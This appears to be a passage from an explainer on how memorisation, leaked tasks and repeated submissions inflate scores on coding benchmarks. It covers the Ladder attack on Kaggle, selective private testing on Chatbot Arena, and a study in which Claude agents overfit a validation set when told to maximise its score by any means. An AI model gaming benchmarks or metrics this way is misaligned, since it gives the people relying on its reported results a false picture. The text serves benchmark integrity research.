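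De Koning and colleagues found signs of both memorisation and brittleness. They measured how predictable each original file was to four open models, since very predictable code may have been in the training data. All four had their largest drops on the most predictable code, which fits memorisation. For three of them, drops also increased on the least predictable code, where brittleness is the likelier cause.

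Paired statistics track what happens to each task. Suppose the public and fresh sets in the worked example have 200 tasks each. On the public set, the model loses 40 tasks (pass to fail) and gains 10 (fail to pass), a net loss of 30, or 15 points. On the fresh set, it loses 16 and gains 10, a net loss of 6, or 3 points. A model that is merely unstable should gain about as many tasks as it loses, as it nearly does on the fresh set, so instability alone does not explain the heavy losses on the public set.

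Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If b tasks are lost and c gained out of n, the standard error of the drop is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

This gives standard errors of 3.4 points for the public set, 2.5 for the fresh set and 4.2 for the excess drop. The 95% interval for the excess drop is about 4 to 20 points. Treating the original and perturbed results as unrelated samples, instead of pairing them by task, would give an interval from −1 to 25, which includes zero. However, pairing cannot correct a poor choice of fresh tasks.

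### When the score does not fall

A steady score after an answer-preserving change doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can remember what a program does without remembering its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on particular functions with reference models that were not. They found *functional memorisation* in between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, meaning that the trained model reproduced the function's behaviour in code different enough that a text comparison would not flag it as a copy, while the reference model did not reproduce the behaviour. Renaming variables might not disrupt this kind of recall, but an answer-changing perturbation would make the recalled behaviour wrong.

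The altered tasks may also have leaked. EvoEval's problems and model answers have been public since 2024, so a newer model could have memorised both the original vowel problem and its lower-case version. It would then pass both, and the excess drop would wrongly suggest that it had memorised neither. Checking the reference solutions, reviewing the descriptions or pairing the results would not reveal this.

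Chen and colleagues reduce the risk by generating each altered project from a random seed when the test starts, so that exact version cannot have been in a model's training data. But their code is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of projects renamed in the same way. The model might then handle new names well while still relying on memorized fixes.

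## How long does a held-out set stay informative?

Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on them, but developers still learn a little about the tasks from every score. Suppose a team runs twenty versions of its agent on a private set, keeps the one that scores best, and builds the next twenty from it. After several rounds, the team has selected for whatever happens to work on those tasks, even though nobody on the team has seen them. How long a set stays informative therefore depends more on how often people use it and how much they learn from each result than on its age.

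### The best of many scores

Suppose a secret set has 500 tasks, and a system would solve 70% of all the tasks that could have been in it. The standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about 2 points. If 100 equally good systems have independent errors, the highest of their scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above 70%, or about 5 points too high. The winner appears to solve 75% of tasks but is no better than the other 99.

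The errors of real systems are correlated. If the set happens to contain many easy tasks, every score rises, but a shift that all the systems share does not help any of them win. When any two systems' results have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the figures needed to estimate this correlation for SWE-bench Verified. The two leading entries each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solve the same 378 and both fail the same 86, so they differ on only 36. Two independent systems with the same scores would differ on about 165. The correlation is 0.78, which reduces the expected excess for the best of 100 systems from 5.1 to 2.4 points.

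| Equally good systems tried | Expected excess if independent (points) | Expected excess at a correlation of 0.78 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

The excess on a real leaderboard is usually smaller still, because the systems are not equally good and only those near the top can win by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the 500 tasks, ranked every entry on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the size of the subsets, they estimated the leaders' excess at 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

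That correction is small relative to the score but large for the ranking, because seven of the 13 record-setting gains on this benchmark in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Private benchmarks have the same problem, since the excess comes from chance in the choice of tasks, not from anyone having seen them.

A held-out set can also stop separating the best systems even if its tasks never leak. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail another 51, so only the remaining 164 can affect their order. Among the top thirty entries, no system was significantly better than the one ranked just below it.

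### Learning from earlier scores

The calculation above assumes that the systems were fixed before anyone saw a score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for k systems fixed in advance and n tasks, the largest error grows roughly with √(log k / n). If each system can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow with √(k / n). Going from 100 systems to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 10.

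*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The participant has to predict hidden yes-or-no labels, and submits many sets of random guesses, keeping those that score above 50%. For each label, the participant then submits the majority answer among the sets kept. Each of these sets is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines their small advantages.

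Suppose someone submits 400 random sets of answers for 4,000 hidden binary labels and sees each set's score. The best single set would score about 52%, but a majority vote among the sets that scored above 50% would score about 57%. That vote would still be right only half the time on any other labels. A team that keeps every change that raises its agent's score does something similar in good faith, since some of those changes helped only by chance on the tasks in the set.

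### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best:

1. The host scores the submission on the hidden set.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than a fixed step, the host rounds it to a multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the host shows the old best again.

With a step of 1 point and a published best of 70%, a participant whose submission scores 70.6% sees 70%. If the submission scores 71.4%, the participant sees 71%, and the next submission has to score more than 72% to raise the published best. This hides the small fluctuations that the attack depends on.

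Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on a set of n tasks, the published best score is very likely to be within order (log k / n)^(1/3) of the true best, whatever strategy the participant uses. The guarantee does not cover submissions that fail to set a new best, and it is very loose for small sets. For 100 submissions and 500 tasks, their formula allows an error of about 40 points.

The method did much better in practice than this worst case. It resisted the attack in simulations, and on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

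A second version requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, rather than a fixed step. For two systems whose results differ on 36 of 500 tasks, one standard error is six tasks, or 1.2 points. The median record rise on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 0.8 points, so this rule would have withheld many of those records until there was a larger improvement.

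The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts, each of which gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method called Thresholdout for analysts who also have a training set that they can study freely. The host keeps a second, hidden set from the same source, and answers each question as follows:

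1. The host calculates the answer, such as a model's accuracy, on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the host adds random noise, the analyst gets the training result.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the hidden result with noise added, and the host deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the host stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If a model scores 81% on the training set and 80% on the hidden set, the answer is 81%, which reveals only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 90% and 78%, the answer is near 78% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise limits how much any answer can reveal about a single hidden example.

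Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a large enough hidden set, every answer is very likely to be close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are so large that guaranteeing 100 answers to within 10 points would take more than a million hidden examples, even with a budget of one. As with the Ladder, smaller sets may work well in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

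Thresholdout would also work poorly for code models if the training set were public tasks. A model that had memorised those tasks would score much higher on them than on the hidden ones, so every query about it would use up some of the budget.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Hosts can also make selection worse by letting developers hide their unsuccessful attempts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4.

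To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the 17-point gap. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Similarity between versions would do little to reduce this inflation, because each version gets different questions from different voters.

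Meta's versions presumably differed, so part of any gain from choosing among them would be a real improvement. The size of the total gain is unclear from the study's simulations, which are reported as showing about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Private testing also lets developers collect the questions that users put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

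Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing their model less often than its rivals. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Researchers have reused some test sets for years with much less damage than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

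Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation to the old ones was an unlikely cause of the drops in accuracy. The 1.7 may partly reflect a ceiling on the old CIFAR-10 set, where the best model scored 98.4%, but that would not explain why the models' ranking stayed the same.

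*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could repeatedly check their place in a public ranking, but a separate test set that was used only once determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation for why a held-out set can stay informative after repeated use is that models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues found that two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder.

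The ranking of models can also survive tuning on the test set, provided everyone does it equally. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and chose the training settings by test score. This inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on the smallest language task. Only two of 40 models changed rank when all were tuned this way, but 18 of the 40 overtook another model when one model was tuned this way and its rivals were tuned properly. Singh and colleagues found this kind of unequal access on Chatbot Arena.

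Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random, whereas an AI agent can use earlier results to plan its next attempt. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, giving them a score after each. Scores on a separate holdout set improved about as much. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did equally well.

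The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

### Does this carry over to code?

The older results may not apply to coding benchmarks, partly because coding benchmarks are much smaller. Recht and colleagues compared models on 50,000 original ImageNet images, which gives about a tenth of the standard error of 500 tasks. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples. For 50 attempts with one-bit feedback and up to seven improvements, their basic formula guarantees accuracy to within 4.7 points on 5,000 examples, but only to within about 15 points on 500.

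Code models can also learn answers from the public repositories they train on, which may contain the fixes. These studies did not test this, and limiting what a leaderboard reveals does not prevent it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorised validation data would bypass their safeguards.

Hidden tests may be leaking too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for signs that models had been exposed to requirements found only in a benchmark's hidden tests. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, it found possible exposure on nine for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and one for the earlier Kimi-K3. If exposure differs this much between models, it can change their ranking as well as raise their scores.

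Cursor's experiment, described earlier, tested this directly. Blocking access to the answers on SWE-bench Multilingual reversed the order of three of the ten pairs among the five models listed. In that experiment, models looked up answers during the test, but remembering different numbers of answers from training could distort the rankings in the same way.

Comparisons between old and refreshed coding benchmarks are less informative than the ImageNet study. Agents score much lower on the fresh issues described earlier than on SWE-bench Verified, but lower scores across all agents don't show whether their ranking changed.

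In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) compare rankings of 11 tools that review code instead of writing it. They scored the tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests and on a stream of new ones, refreshed daily. Rankings by precision, the share of a tool's comments that were useful, had a correlation of 0.69 between the two sets, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.94. Rankings by F1, which also counts the problems a tool missed, did not agree. Experts defined the problems in the fixed set, while developers' reactions defined them in the stream, so the disagreement may not be due to the fixed set's age.

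*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that stronger tiers of models tend to do better on most coding tasks, but the order of closely matched models can change from one task to another. Its own comparison is small. The evidence suggests that an old coding benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones after it stops ranking the leaders reliably.

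### Rotating and enlarging the set

A host can replace tasks regularly so that no set receives too many submissions. This makes scores noisier if the supply of tasks is limited. Dividing 500 tasks into five blocks and using one at a time raises the standard error from 2.0 to 4.6 points at a true pass rate of 70%. Blocks may also differ in difficulty, so the host has to run some systems on both the old and new blocks to compare results over time.

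Enlarging the set reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. According to Xu and colleagues, the winner's expected excess falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the 0.9-point excess on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500. A larger set can also distinguish more systems if their abilities differ enough. Liu and colleagues found a significant difference in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, although those systems varied far more in ability.

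### Private sets and audit trails

Private sets protect against answers spreading across the web. However, testing a closed model through its developer's servers requires sending the tasks there, so the set stays secret only if the developer does not use them. Outsiders also cannot check a private set for faulty tests.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects to benchmarks that developers keep fully private. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but published nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Developers also have an interest in the result. Zhang and colleagues, citing the company DeepSource, say that every vendor of code-review tools that publishes a benchmark ranks first on it.

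Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and internal benchmarks. Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what steps were taken against leaks, and what remains uncertain. The host would also publish a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

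The second score can change the ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed the tasks it had flagged as faulty from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and several leading entries moved three or more places.

Careful review takes a lot of work. The engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, described earlier, carried out 1,430 task reviews. The audit came after the best score had already reached 80.3%, but an audit has to happen early to be of much use.

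Openness also conflicts with secrecy, because publishing what the hidden tests require would help developers pass them. A host that rotates its tasks can avoid most of this conflict by publishing only summary results while a block of tasks is in use and the full details after retiring it.

Ganhotra's list would be more useful if it included the number of versions each developer had tested. In the earlier example of equally good systems with a correlation of 0.78, a single attempt that beat a known 70% baseline by 2 points would be convincing only if chance variation were small. The best of 100 attempts would gain more than 2 points from luck alone.
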